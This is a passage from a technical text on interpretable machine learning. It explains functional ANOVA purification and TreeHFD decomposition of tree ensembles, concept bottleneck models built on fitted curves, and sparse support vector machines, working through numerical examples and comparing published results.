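One ensemble might store this as +2 for each high feature and another +4 if both are high. A reader would conclude that the features reinforce each other. Another ensemble might store +6 for each high feature and −4 if at least one is high, which suggests that the features weaken each other. Both give the predictions in the table. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same function of yes-or-no features can look like an AND, an OR or neither, depending on how the model divides it into main effects and interactions.

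Their solution is to count as interaction only what the main effects cannot express. In a purified table, every row and every column therefore has an average of zero. With equal weights for all four cells, the calculation goes as follows. The row averages are 1 and 5. The program moves them to the effect of $x_1$, which leaves −1 and 1 in the first row and −3 and 3 in the second. The column averages are now −2 and +2, and the program moves these to the effect of $x_2$. Finally it moves the average of 1 and 5 into the intercept:

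$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&8\end{pmatrix} = 3 + \begin{pmatrix}-2&-2\\+2&+2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-2&+2\\-2&+2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}+1&-1\\-1&+1\end{pmatrix}$$

Raising either feature from low to high adds 4 to the prediction on average. The prediction is 1 higher than the main effects alone give when the features match, and 1 lower when they differ. Both ensembles above give this result.

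### The same model with different data

Equal weights make sense if all four combinations are equally common. Now suppose $x_1$ is high in 20% of cases, independently of $x_2$, which is still high in half of all cases. The model's four predictions stay the same, but the averages change.

| | $x_1$ high in 50% of cases | $x_1$ high in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 3 | 1.8 |
| Effect of $x_1$ (low, high) | −2, +2 | −0.8, +3.2 |
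| Effect of $x_2$ (low, high) | −2, +2 | −1.4, +1.4 |
| Interaction, $x_1$ low | +1, −1 | +0.4, −0.4 |
| Interaction, $x_1$ high | −1, +1 | −1.6, +1.6 |

The effect of $x_2$ shrinks because a high $x_2$ adds 2 to the prediction when $x_1$ is low and 6 when $x_1$ is high. The main effect averages the two, and the 6 now has less weight. Both columns of the table are correct. Lengerich and colleagues argue that a plotted effect has meaning only for a model and a data distribution together. Two hospitals can get different blood pressure curves from the same risk model if their patients differ, so a chart should show which patients the average covers.

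The right weights are those of the population the model will be used on, but nobody knows them exactly. Lengerich and colleagues compare three substitutes. Uniform weights are the same for every cell, including combinations that never occur. Empirical weights are the number of training rows in each cell, and many cells may have few or none. The third substitute is the sum of the first two.

They applied the method to models of house prices, reoffending and deaths in intensive care. In a depth-2 ensemble for California, the unpurified heat map of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed the error, which came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco on the rows and columns of the map. In models that imitated COMPAS, the strength of the main effects varied considerably with the weights.

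Purification also matters for explainable boosting machines, but less, because they fit the main effects before the pairs. In the intensive care model, purification hardly changed the curve for age but greatly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that is involved in many interactions. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals, because noise hidden in the heat maps moved into the curves.

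Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale of the outcome. If rain halves bicycle rentals at every hour, it removes 100 of 200 rentals in the rush hour and 10 of 20 at night, so a model of the number of rentals needs an interaction between rain and the hour. A model of the logarithm of rentals subtracts 0.69 for rain at every hour, so it needs no interaction. Lengerich and colleagues confirm with simulated data that their algorithm finds an interaction in $x_1x_2$ but not in $\log(x_1x_2)$.

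### Dividing one prediction among the features

Once the effects are known, the program can compute how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. Yang and colleagues call this step attribution. Each feature receives its main effect and an equal share of every interaction it takes part in:

$$z_j = f_j(x_j) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k) + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k<l} f_{jkl}(x_j,x_k,x_l) + \dots$$

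When both features in the small table are high, the prediction is 8. With equal weights, each feature gets 2 plus half of 1, or 2.5. Adding both to the intercept of 3 gives 8.

These contributions are Shapley values. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages what a player adds to a group over all orders in which the players could join. Here the players are features, and a group of features is worth the sum of all effects that involve only its members. If $x_1$ joins first, it adds its main effect of 2, and if it joins second, it also adds the interaction of 1, so its average contribution is 2.5. Calculating Shapley values can be very slow for an arbitrary model, but a shallow ensemble has few effects, so the program can compute them exactly.

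Shapley values depend on the data too. If $x_1$ is high in only 20% of cases, the same prediction of 8 consists of an intercept of 1.8, a contribution of 4.0 from $x_1$ and 2.2 from $x_2$. Shapley values also don't show the interaction, since a contribution of 2.5 could equally come from a feature that acts on its own. This is a reason to show the charts as well.

### What correlated features do to the effects

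So far the two features have been independent. Suppose instead that each is high in half of the cases and that the two agree in 80% of all cases. The average prediction is now 3.6. Among cases with a high $x_2$ the average is 6.8, which is 3.2 above the overall average. Most of these cases also have a high $x_1$, which accounts for part of the 3.2, so it would be wrong to plot 3.2 as the effect of $x_2$.

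The decomposition handles this with a condition called hierarchical orthogonality. For a pair, it requires that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)\mid x_j\big] = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)\mid x_k\big] = 0$$

If either feature is held at any fixed value, the interaction must average to zero over the cases that actually occur. The two main effects may still be correlated with each other. *SAILS* gives an equivalent version of this condition for any weight function, such as the joint density of the features.

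One pass over the rows and columns is no longer enough to meet the condition. After the program moves the row averages of 0.4 and 6.8, the columns have averages of −1.28 and +1.28. Moving those gives the rows new averages of +0.77 and −0.77. Each further correction is 60% as large as the last, so the program repeats the two steps until the corrections are negligible. It ends with main effects of −2 and +2 for both features, and an interaction of +0.4 when the features agree and −1.6 when they differ.

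Correlation can also create main effects where the formula seems to have none. Suppose the outcome is the product of two normally distributed features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. When $x_1$ is 2, $x_2$ averages 1, so the product averages 2. The product also averages 2 when $x_1$ is −2, because $x_2$ then averages −1. Knowing $x_1$ alone therefore helps to predict the product. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) derives a main effect of $0.4\,(x_1^2 - 1)$ for $x_1$. It would be zero if the features were independent.

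### Estimating the effects from a sample

The algorithm of Lengerich and colleagues needs the joint distribution of the features. Bénard objects that a designer usually has only a sample, and that estimating a distribution over many features from a sample is very difficult. The alternative, TreeHFD, avoids most of the difficulty by decomposing one tree at a time. ("HFD" stands for Hoeffding functional decomposition, another name for the functional ANOVA decomposition.)

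1. For each tree, the program extends every threshold across the whole range of the other features, which turns the tree's irregular boxes into a regular grid. If a tree splits the hour at seven and ten and also splits on the type of day, the grid has three by two cells.
2. Each effect gets one unknown value per interval or cell. In this example there are three for the hour, two for the type of day and six for the pair, plus an intercept.
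3. The program finds the values by least squares. They should add up to the tree's prediction for every row in the sample, and each interaction should average zero along every row and column of the grid.
4. It adds up the results for all trees.

The calculation for each tree involves only the features that tree uses, so the total number of features matters little as long as the trees are shallow. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows, but exponentially with tree depth. For deep trees, the program can cut off the lowest splits first. When no row of the sample falls in a cell, the program gives it the value of a neighbouring cell.

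Bénard tested TreeHFD on 5,000 simulated rows with six features and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. The outcome was $\sin(2\pi x_1) + x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ plus noise, so $x_5$ and $x_6$ had no influence. The correct effects follow from the formula, and the table gives the mean squared distance between the estimated and correct effects. TreeSHAP is a fast version of SHAP for tree ensembles and can also compute interactions.

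| Method | Main effects of $x_1$ to $x_4$ | Main effects of $x_5$ and $x_6$ | The two interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeHFD | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.03 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.06 to 0.23 | 0.002 | 0.27 to 0.35 |

The comparison puts TreeSHAP at a disadvantage because it was not designed to estimate this decomposition. The boosting machine matches TreeHFD on the features that matter, but it also produces curves for $x_5$ and $x_6$, which do not matter, much like the false curve Hu and colleagues found in their simulation. Even with 40,000 rows, its combined error for these two features was still 0.025, while TreeHFD's had fallen below 0.001.

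The standard versions of SHAP also have difficulties with correlated features. The observational version averages over cases similar to the one being explained, so it can credit a feature the model never uses because that feature is correlated with one the model does use. The interventional version gives unused features no credit, but it replaces feature values independently of each other and so evaluates the model on combinations that hardly exist, such as a newborn weighing 70 kilograms. Bénard proves that TreeHFD's target also gives unused features no credit, although it uses only combinations that occur.

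On nine real datasets, Bénard used TreeHFD to decompose ordinary XGBoost models, with trees up to six splits deep, into only main effects and pairwise interactions. The remainder had between 0.1% and 3% of the predictions' variance. The correlation between an interaction and its main effects, which should be zero, was at most 0.07, whereas with TreeSHAP it was often above 0.5. In the model of California house prices, TreeHFD's curve for longitude showed a peak at San Francisco that TreeSHAP's curve largely missed, because TreeSHAP left much of the effect in the interaction with latitude.

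A residual of 3% is not negligible, because it corresponds to a typical gap of 17% of the predictions' standard deviation. For such deep trees, the charts are therefore a post-hoc explanation with a measured error. A designer can avoid the gap by limiting the depth to two, or by discarding the trees and using the sum of the charts as the model.

TreeHFD also assumes that every combination of feature values is possible, which is often untrue of real tables. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) derives a direct formula for tables with only categorical features and compares it with TreeHFD, an approximate method.

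### Removing effects that contribute little

A correct decomposition can still have too many parts. Yang and colleagues therefore prune it. They treat the output of each effect as a feature in a linear model:

$$\hat y = b + \sum_J \beta_J\, f_J(x_J)$$

Here $J$ runs over all single features, pairs and triples in the decomposition. A first fit with the Lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients $\beta_J$, sets many of them to exactly zero. The program then tests whether adding or dropping single effects changes the performance by more than a threshold. Finally, it refits the remaining coefficients without the penalty, which may make each remaining curve taller or flatter but keeps its shape. Unlike purification, pruning changes the predictions, so the designer has to test the pruned model again.

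On the artificial Friedman data, pruning reduced the depth-2 ensemble's 10 main effects and 45 pairwise interactions to the five main effects and one interaction in the formula that generated the data. The test error fell from an average of 0.509 over ten unpruned models to about 0.425, because the removed effects had mostly fitted noise, but it was still well above GAMI-Net's.

For credit card defaults in Taiwan, a model with monotone curves shrank from 18 main effects and 97 pairwise interactions to 15 main effects and 24 interactions, with the same AUC of about 0.772. For the simulated credit applications, all 7 main effects and 15 pairwise interactions remained.

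Bicycle rentals are a harder test of the claim that shallow ensembles are readable. Yang and colleagues chose the depth-3 model because it was more accurate than the depth-2 one. They report that 8 main effects, 37 pairs and 46 triples remained after pruning, which raised the error from 0.406 to 0.408. (Eight features form only 28 different pairs, so the 37 must include duplicates or be a mistake.) The triples are the hardest part of the model to read. The most important one combines the season, the day of the week and the felt temperature. In one season, its contribution rises with the temperature on Tuesdays and Wednesdays and falls on Saturdays. Showing the whole effect takes 28 curves, one for each combination of season and day of the week.

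In Lipton's terms, such a model is still decomposable, but nobody will understand it as a whole from 46 three-feature interactions. The depth-2 ensemble has no such interactions and had an average error of 0.413, so it would be the better choice for most purposes.

### Curves for concept scores

The same decomposition can serve as the label predictor of a concept bottleneck model. Most bottlenecks built on a vision-language model use a linear combination of concept scores. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* that this favours irrelevant concepts, because a straight line fits the effect of a score badly. In their models, the curve for a score's effect is typically flat for low scores, rises or falls steeply around a threshold, and is flat again for high scores.

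A simulated example shows how an irrelevant concept gets in. The class logit depends only on the score $g_1$. It is 0 up to a score of 0.5 and then rises as $10(g_1 - 0.5)$. A second score, $g_2$, has no influence on the class but contains information about the first concept. It falls from 1 to 0 as $g_1$ goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 0. Apart from a little noise, the logit is exactly

$$10\,g_1 + 5\,g_2 - 5$$

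A linear model with $g_1$ alone explains about 80% of the variance, and adding $g_2$ raises this to 94%. The concept $g_2$ does not matter, but the linear model gives it real weight to compensate for not being able to fit the curved effect of $g_1$. TreeHFD explains 99% of the variance with a curve for $g_1$ and an almost flat line for $g_2$.

To build the model, Bénard and colleagues compute each concept's score with CLIP and rescale it to range from 0 to 1 over the training images. For every class, they train XGBoost to separate that class from the rest and decompose the result with TreeHFD. They keep the effects with the largest variance, up to a budget such as five concepts per class. If at least 80% of a curve's total movement is upwards, they require it to rise throughout, and they likewise require mostly falling curves to fall throughout. They then train again with only the chosen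 concepts. The budget is so small that no interaction is ever kept, so a reader sees only a few curves per class.

To test the selection, they added a faulty copy of every concept, made by capping the concept's scores and adding noise. The table shows the results with an average of five concepts per class. Accuracy weights every class equally. The last two columns show the share of chosen concepts that are faulty copies.

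| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, curves | Faulty copies, linear | Faulty copies, curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 57.5% | 67.7% | 78% | 0% |
| xView (objects from above) | 3 | 90.6% | 94.2% | 59% | 0% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 83.0% | 86.4% | 50% | 0% |
| RESISC (aerial images) | 45 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 42% | 3.5% |
| CUB | 200 | 44.1% | 40.4% | 72% | 24% |
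| ImageNet | 1,000 | 41.2% | 60.5% | 72% | 3.8% |

The curves were more accurate on all datasets except CUB, where 30 training images per species are too few to estimate the curves' shapes well. With ten concepts per class, the linear models caught up on several datasets, but partly by using concepts that make no sense. On EuroSAT, for example, the linear model counted "streetlights and road signs" as evidence for "sea and lake" even with five concepts per class.

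Replacing XGBoost and TreeHFD with explainable boosting machines gave better results on the two datasets with the fewest classes, including 73.7% on Waterbirds. The explainable boosting machines did very badly on RESISC and CUB, but Bénard and colleagues had cut their training from 50,000 rounds to 1,000 to save time, so those results are weak evidence about the method.

The planted copies are easy to weed out because each contains strictly less information than its original. Real concept lists also contain overlapping concepts where neither is clearly better. The proof that irrelevant concepts drop out also requires that no concept's score can be calculated from the other scores. This cannot hold when there are more concepts than CLIP's 768 dimensions, and the lists for RESISC and ImageNet were far longer than that. The selection still worked well on both datasets, although the proof does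 not guarantee it.

For a single image, the program looks for a smallest set of concepts, called a prime implicant, that guarantees the decision whatever the other concepts' scores. One satellite image of a highway had seven concepts in the highway logit, and four of them were enough, including "on-ramps and off-ramps" and "markings and lanes for traffic". On average, about half of the chosen concepts sufficed. A designer can use the size of this set to choose the length of an explanation, which is better justified than showing an arbitrary top five.

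Bénard and colleagues also trained the curves to imitate an object detector for aerial photographs. With five concepts per class, the curves agreed with the detector on 90% of objects, compared with 67% for a linear model. The curves show how the system decides only if they replace the detector as the classifier. Otherwise they are a surrogate that mispredicts the detector's output for about one object in ten.

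The method reduces inter-concept leakage but not task leakage, as Bénard and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example, where two sparrow species have "striped chest" scores of 0.61 and 0.64, a tree can put a threshold between the scores, and the selection will keep the concept. The curve would at least show a sudden jump at about 0.625. A reader could see from the jump that something other than stripes was affecting the prediction, but would have to go back to the images to find out what.

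## Training a support vector machine on few features

A linear support vector machine trained on thousands of features, such as gene measurements, is readable only if most of its weights are zero. Ordinary training does not produce such a model, so the designer has to change the training problem.

### Why ordinary training keeps almost every feature

The standard soft-margin problem is

$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac12\sum_j w_j^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i + b)\ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0$$

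The slack $\xi_i$ measures how far training point $i$ falls short of its side of the margin. It is 0 for a point on or beyond the margin and above 1 for a misclassified one. The constant $C$ sets how heavily training penalizes slack. The margin is one divided by the length of $w$, so a small sum of squared weights means a wide margin.

Because the penalty squares each weight, training gains little by reducing a small weight to zero. Cutting a weight from 1 to 0.9 lowers the sum of squares by 0.19, but cutting it from 0.1 to 0 lowers the sum by only 0.01. *Feature selection in linear Support Vector Machines via a hard cardinality constraint* (Bomze, D'Onofrio and colleagues, 2024) uses the support vectors to explain why few weights reach exactly zero. The solution has the form $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, so a feature gets a weight of zero only if its values cancel exactly across the support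 vectors, which is unlikely.

Suppose the point (2, 1) belongs to class +1, the point (−2, −1) belongs to class −1, and $C$ is 1. By symmetry $b$ is 0, so both points reach the margin if $2w_1 + w_2 \ge 1$. The weights (0.4, 0.2) satisfy this condition with the smallest sum of squares, so training keeps the second feature even though the first alone separates the classes.

### Penalising absolute weights

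The l1 support vector machine replaces the squared weights in the penalty with their absolute values, $\sum_j |w_j|$. Cutting a weight from 0.1 to 0 now reduces the penalty as much as cutting it from 1 to 0.9. In the example, the weights (0.4, 0.2) have a penalty of 0.6 and the weights (0.5, 0) have a penalty of 0.5, so training drops the second feature. The margin narrows from 2.24 to 2. Bomze and colleagues attribute a relative loss of accuracy in l1 models to the fact that they don't maximise this margin.

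The penalty also depends on the units. If the designer measures the second feature in units a tenth the size, the points become (2, 10) and (−2, −10), and the solution with the smallest penalty is (0, 0.1), which uses the second feature instead of the first. Designers therefore usually rescale all columns to the same spread before training.

*Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022) objects instead that the penalty also biases the weights it keeps by shrinking them. A designer can reduce this bias by retraining on only the selected features without the l1 penalty. A more basic limitation is that nobody can tell in advance how many features a given $C$ will leave. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, call this weak and indirect control.

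The elastic net uses both penalties:

$$\lambda_1\sum_j |w_j| + \frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$$

With $\lambda_2 = 1$ and $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, the original example gives the weights (0.42, 0.16), which lie between the two earlier solutions. Once $\lambda_1$ reaches 0.5, the second weight is zero. The squared term matters most when features are correlated, because it favours sharing weight between them.

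### Setting a hard limit

A designer who wants at most ten features can also demand exactly that. The l0 "norm" of $w$ is the number of its nonzero entries, and the training problem becomes

$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac12\sum_j w_j^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to the margin constraints and}\quad \lVert w\rVert_0\le k$$

With $k = 1$, the example has two candidate solutions. Using only the first feature requires a weight of 0.5 and gives an objective value of 0.125, while using only the second requires a weight of 1 and gives 0.5. The first value is lower, so the solution is (0.5, 0), as with l1.

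Comparing all candidates is impossible for a real gene table, since there are more than $10^{92}$ ways to choose 30 genes from 15,000. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Solvers can still often manage it in a mixed-integer form, which adds an on-off switch $z_j$ for each feature. Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, write this form for regression, and the same constraints work here:

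$$-M z_j \le w_j \le M z_j,\qquad \sum_j z_j\le k,\qquad z_j\in\{0,1\}$$

When a switch is 0, the weight must be 0. When it is 1, the weight may lie anywhere between $-M$ and $M$.

The constant $M$ must be at least as large as the largest weight in the true solution. Suppose the designer sets it to 0.4, the largest weight in the ordinary solution. The one-feature solution needs a weight of 0.5, so the solver returns (0.4, 0) instead, with both points inside the margin. The solver reports this solution as optimal because it is the best one available with $M$ set too low.

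A very large $M$ allows the right solution but makes it harder to find. Solvers start from a relaxed problem in which switches may take any value between 0 and 1. With $M = 10$, the solution to the relaxed problem is the weights (0.4, 0.2) with the switches at 0.04 and 0.02. These add up to far less than one feature, so the limit has no effect, and the solver has to try fixing switches one after another. With $M = 0.5$, the solution to the relaxed problem is already (0.5, 0). Very large values can also cause numerical errors. If $M$ were 100,000, a solver that treats a switch of 0.00001 as off would allow a weight of 1 for that feature.

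Any solution that respects the limit on features gives a safe value for $M$. If its objective value is $U$, no weight in the best solution can exceed $\sqrt{2U}$ in absolute value, because half its square would then be more than $U$. In the example, $U = 0.125$ gives $M = 0.5$. Gambella and colleagues also mention formulations that don't need $M$.

The switches make other limits easy to express. If measuring feature $j$ costs $c_j$, the constraint $\sum_j c_j z_j \le B$ caps the total cost at $B$, so a scan uses more of the budget than a blood pressure reading. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming for Feature Selection in Support Vector Machine* (Labbé, Martínez-Merino and Rodríguez-Chía, 2018) uses a budget constraint to limit the number of features in advance. Several columns, such as all the results of one blood test, can also share a switch, so that the model uses all of them or none.

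A fixed penalty per feature can miss models that a limit on the number of features would find. *Cardinality Minimization, Constraints, and Regularization* (Tillmann, Bienstock and colleagues, 2021) gives a small regression example where the best error is 1 with no features, 0.8 with one and 0 with two. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per feature, the totals of error and penalty are 1, $0.8 + \lambda$ and $2\lambda$. One feature beats none only if $\lambda$ is below 0.2, and beats two only if $\lambda$ is above 0.8. No $\lambda$ meets both conditions, so the one-feature model is never selected, although it is the best model under a limit of one feature.

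### How the solvers search

Training a support vector machine with an l1 penalty and the hinge loss is a linear program. Each weight is written as $w_j = u_j - v_j$, with $u_j, v_j \ge 0$, and $|w_j|$ in the penalty is replaced by $u_j + v_j$. Standard software can then find the exact optimum. This solution minimizes the l1 objective, but it may not be the best model with that number of features.

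Landeros and Lange (2021), in *Algorithms for Sparse Support Vector Machines*, approach the limit gradually. Their proximal distance method adds a penalty for being far from any model with $k$ features:

$$L(w) + \frac{\rho}{2(p-k+1)}\,\text{dist}(w, S_k)^2$$

Here $L$ is the squared slack averaged over the training points and halved, $p$ is the number of features, and $S_k$ is the set of weight vectors with at most $k$ nonzero entries. The nearest member of $S_k$ keeps the $k$ largest weights and sets the rest to zero. For (0.4, 0.2) and $k = 1$ it is (0.4, 0), at a squared distance of 0.04. The program raises $\rho$ step by step until the distance is negligible. (With a nonlinear kernel, the same limit would apply to support vectors instead of features.)

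This method can miss the best solution because the set $S_k$ is not convex, so the result can depend on the starting point. For example, the midpoint between two models that each use a different single feature has two features. When Landeros and Lange started from 100 random points per dataset, test accuracy varied more than the other measures but had no substantial outliers.

Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*, obtain a guarantee by outer approximation. They define $c(s)$ as the lowest cost that training can reach with the subset $s$, where $s_j$ is 1 for a chosen feature. Because this function is convex, its tangent at any subset gives a lower bound for all others. In the notation used here, the slope for feature $j$ is

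$$g_j = -\tfrac12\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_{ij}\Big)^2$$

A single trained model therefore supplies slopes even for features it does not use. The search in the two-point example, with $k = 1$, takes two rounds:

1. The program starts with the second feature, which costs 0.5. The slopes are −2 and −0.5, so the bound for the first feature alone is 0.5 − 2 + 0.5 = −1. A better model may exist.
2. The program trains on the first feature and gets a cost of 0.125. The new tangent gives a bound of 0.125 for this subset, and the first tangent gives 0.5 for the second feature alone. No other choice can be cheaper, so the program stops.

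In a large problem the program usually starts from an l1 solution and may need thousands of tangents. It often finds the best subset early and spends most of its time proving that no other subset is better. As Tillmann and colleagues point out, mixed-integer solvers report a bound on the remaining error, so a designer who stops the program early still knows how far the model could be from the best one. If the best model so far has an objective value of 0.125 and the lower bound is 0.1, no model within the feature limit can improve on it by more than 0.025.

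Bomze and colleagues improve the bounds by relaxing the problem into a semidefinite program, in which a matrix replaces the products of the variables. They then use conic decomposition to break the matrix into small blocks, which makes the program faster to solve without weakening the bound. According to Vidal and Ferry, the relaxations are tighter than those of the classical formulations with $M$.

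| Approach | Guarantee | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program for l1 | Best l1 model, not the best $k$ features | 14,858 genes |
| Proximal distance (Landeros and Lange) | None for the best $k$ features | 10,000 genes in about half an hour |
| Outer approximation (Bertsimas and colleagues) | Best $k$ features if it runs to the end | Tens of thousands of rows and features in minutes |
| Conic decomposition (Bomze and colleagues) | Best $k$ features with the exact version, none with the quick one | Classical benchmark datasets |

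These scales depend heavily on the data. According to *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models*, mixed-integer solvers for logistic regression are orders of magnitude slower than the paper's own heuristics and need a fairly strong squared penalty. *Learning Sparse Classifiers* (Dedieu, Hazimeh and Mazumder, 2020) reports an exact algorithm that handles about 50,000 features in a few minutes, and approximate algorithms that handle about a million in times comparable to those of l1 methods.

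### Error, features kept and running time

Bertsimas and colleagues compared their hard limit with an l1 support vector machine. They chose the settings by validation on four fifths of each dataset and tested on the remaining fifth.

| Dataset | Features available | Kept, hard limit | Kept, l1 | Test error, hard limit | Test error, l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (diagnostic) | 30 | 3 | 9 | 4.4% | 8.0% |
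| Breast cancer | 9 | 6 | 9 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Spam | 57 | 55 | 57 | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| Chess endgames | 37 | 36 | 35 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Biodegradable chemicals | 41 | 30 | 29 | 13.7% | 12.3% |

They conclude that the hard limit gives sparser models without reducing accuracy. That holds for the first three datasets in the table, but on the last two the hard limit kept one more feature and made more errors. The accuracy advantage in the first row is also smaller than it looks, since the percentages correspond to 5 and 9 mistakes among about 113 test cases. The reduction from nine features to three is the more useful result.

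The benefit was clearer on gene data. For 1,145 lung cancer patients with one of two tumour types, the model with a hard limit selected 30 of 14,858 genes and reached an AUC of 0.975, while the l1 model selected 172 and reached 0.970. Logistic regression with a hard limit selected 50 genes on the same patients, so 30 partly reflects the choice of loss and is not the number of genes that matter.

Landeros and Lange obtained a less favourable result on a different set of cancer data, which covers five tumour types and 10,000 genes. They trained one classifier for every pair of classes, and the table gives the average number of features per classifier. The times are for the search for the best settings.

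| Dataset | Accuracy, hard limit | Accuracy, l1 | Features, hard limit | Features, l1 | Seconds, hard limit | Seconds, l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, 2 of 500 features matter | 99.5% | 97.8% | 2 | 45 | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Gene splicing, 180 features | 95.0% | 95.1% | 13 | 70 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Cancer types, 10,000 genes | 95.6% | 100% | 10 | 51 | 1,750 | 10 |

On the artificial data, an ordinary support vector machine with all 500 features was only 76% accurate, so removing irrelevant features can greatly improve predictions. On the cancer data, training with a hard limit on the number of features took about 170 times as long and produced a less accurate model. A faster version of the method kept all 10,000 genes, far above the limit.

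Distinguishing five tumour types pair by pair takes ten classifiers. If each uses ten genes, the complete model could use up to 100 different genes, and Landeros and Lange warn that different pairs may depend on different features.

Some of their l1 results may understate what l1 can do. On the nine-feature breast cancer data that both teams used, their l1 model misclassified 9.2% of test cases, while the l1 model of Bertsimas and colleagues misclassified 2.9%. The teams used different test sets and losses, but a gap this large suggests a poorly configured baseline. The experiments support using the hard limit to get shorter feature lists, but they show no reliable gain in accuracy on real data.

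### Choosing the number of features

The usual way to choose $k$ is to train with several values and compare accuracy on held-out data. A model with too few features lacks information, and one with too many fits noise. Both effects appear in Landeros and Lange's artificial data, where test accuracy was about 77% with all 500 features, 93% with 50, 98% with five, 99.5% with the two that mattered, and 83% with only one.

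Real data rarely have such a sharp peak. If validation accuracy is nearly the same for 8, 12 and 20 features, a designer who wants a readable model should take 8. The designer must also repeat the feature search inside every training fold. A designer who picks the best 30 genes using all patients before splitting the data has let the validation patients influence the choice, so the estimated accuracy will be too high.

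The constant $C$ interacts with $k$, so the designer has to tune both. Bertsimas and colleagues start with a strong squared penalty and repeatedly halve it. *Cross-validated feature selection using least-squares support vector machines for binary classification* (2026) cites a formulation that builds cross-validation into the mixed-integer problem, so the solver chooses the features and their number together.

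Tuning l1 by validation tends to select too many features. In simulations where 30 of 1,000 features mattered, l1 kept including irrelevant ones as the number of rows grew, while the number chosen with a hard limit approached 30. The labels contained no noise, which favours exact selection. For regression, Gambella and colleagues report that whether best subset selection or l1 is more accurate depends on the noise.

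Bertsimas and colleagues also prove how many rows are enough for the true features to give the fewest training errors, with high probability:

$$n_0 < \text{constant}\cdot(2+\sigma^2)\,k\,\log(p-k)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Doubling the number of relevant features roughly doubles the number of rows needed, but increasing the columns from 1,000 to 10,000 with $k = 30$ raises the bound by only about a third. The proof assumes independent features with equal weights and a known $k$. Gene measurements do not meet these assumptions, since many genes are active together.

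### When the selected features change

Correlated features can make the selection arbitrary. For example, if the training points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with labels +1 and −1 respectively, the two features are identical and a model without slack only needs $w_1 + w_2 \ge 1$. Any nonnegative weights that add up to 1 minimize the l1 penalty, so (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.7) are all optimal, and which one the designer sees depends on the software's internal rules.

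A tiny difference between samples then changes which feature l1 selects. If the next sample contains (1, 1.01) and (−1, −1.01), l1 selects only the second feature. With 0.99 instead of 1.01, it selects only the first. A reader who compares the two models would think that they rely on different causes. The elastic net with $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ selects both features, and its weights hardly change, from (0.5, 0.5) for the identical features to about (0.49, 0.50) for the sample with 1.01.

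A hard limit of one feature has the same problem as l1, because either feature gives an objective value of exactly 0.5. An exact solver does not help, since it proves only that a subset is the best for this sample and these settings. Vidal and Ferry relate such ties to the Rashomon effect, in which many models predict about equally well from different features.

A designer can measure the instability by resampling:

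1. Draw 100 random halves of the rows.
2. Repeat the whole training procedure on each half, including any rescaling of the columns.
3. Record how often each feature appears in the model.
4. For each pair of models, divide the number of features they share by the number that appear in at least one of them.

Two lists of ten genes that share six contain 14 different genes, so their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. Two random lists of 30 genes out of 14,858 would share 0.06 genes on average, so lists of that length that share three genes are far from random. But a doctor who received both would still see two largely different explanations.

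Selection frequencies can mislead when columns are near-copies of each other. If half of the models select one of two such genes and half select the other, each gene looks unreliable, although every model contains one of them. The designer should therefore group strongly correlated columns and also count how often each group appears. Another check is to exclude a selected feature by setting $z_j = 0$ and retrain. In the first example, excluding the first feature raises the objective from 0.125 to 0.5, so the data clearly support selecting it. In the example with identical features, excluding either one leaves the objective unchanged.

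### Reading a short list of weights

Even a stable list of selected features does not show which features cause the class. A gene can separate two tumour types because it marks the tissue in which each one grows, without driving either, so finding a treatment target requires an experiment that changes the gene. A weight of zero is also not evidence that a feature is unrelated to the class. In the example with identical features, the l1 penalty may give the second feature a weight of zero although it predicts the class exactly as well as the first.

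A single weight can be hard to interpret, even as a description of the model. In the artificial data of Landeros and Lange, the two relevant features are strongly correlated and have true weights of −10 and 10, so the class depends on the difference between them. The weight of 10 means that more of its feature makes class +1 more likely only if the other feature stays fixed, but in such data the two usually change together.

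Preprocessing can hide further features behind the weights. Krell (2015), in *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification*, argues that the preprocessing steps and the classifier have to be read as one decision procedure. Suppose a matrix $A$ first turns the raw measurements $x$ into summary features $Ax$. The score is then

$$w\cdot(Ax) + b = (A^{T}w)\cdot x + b$$

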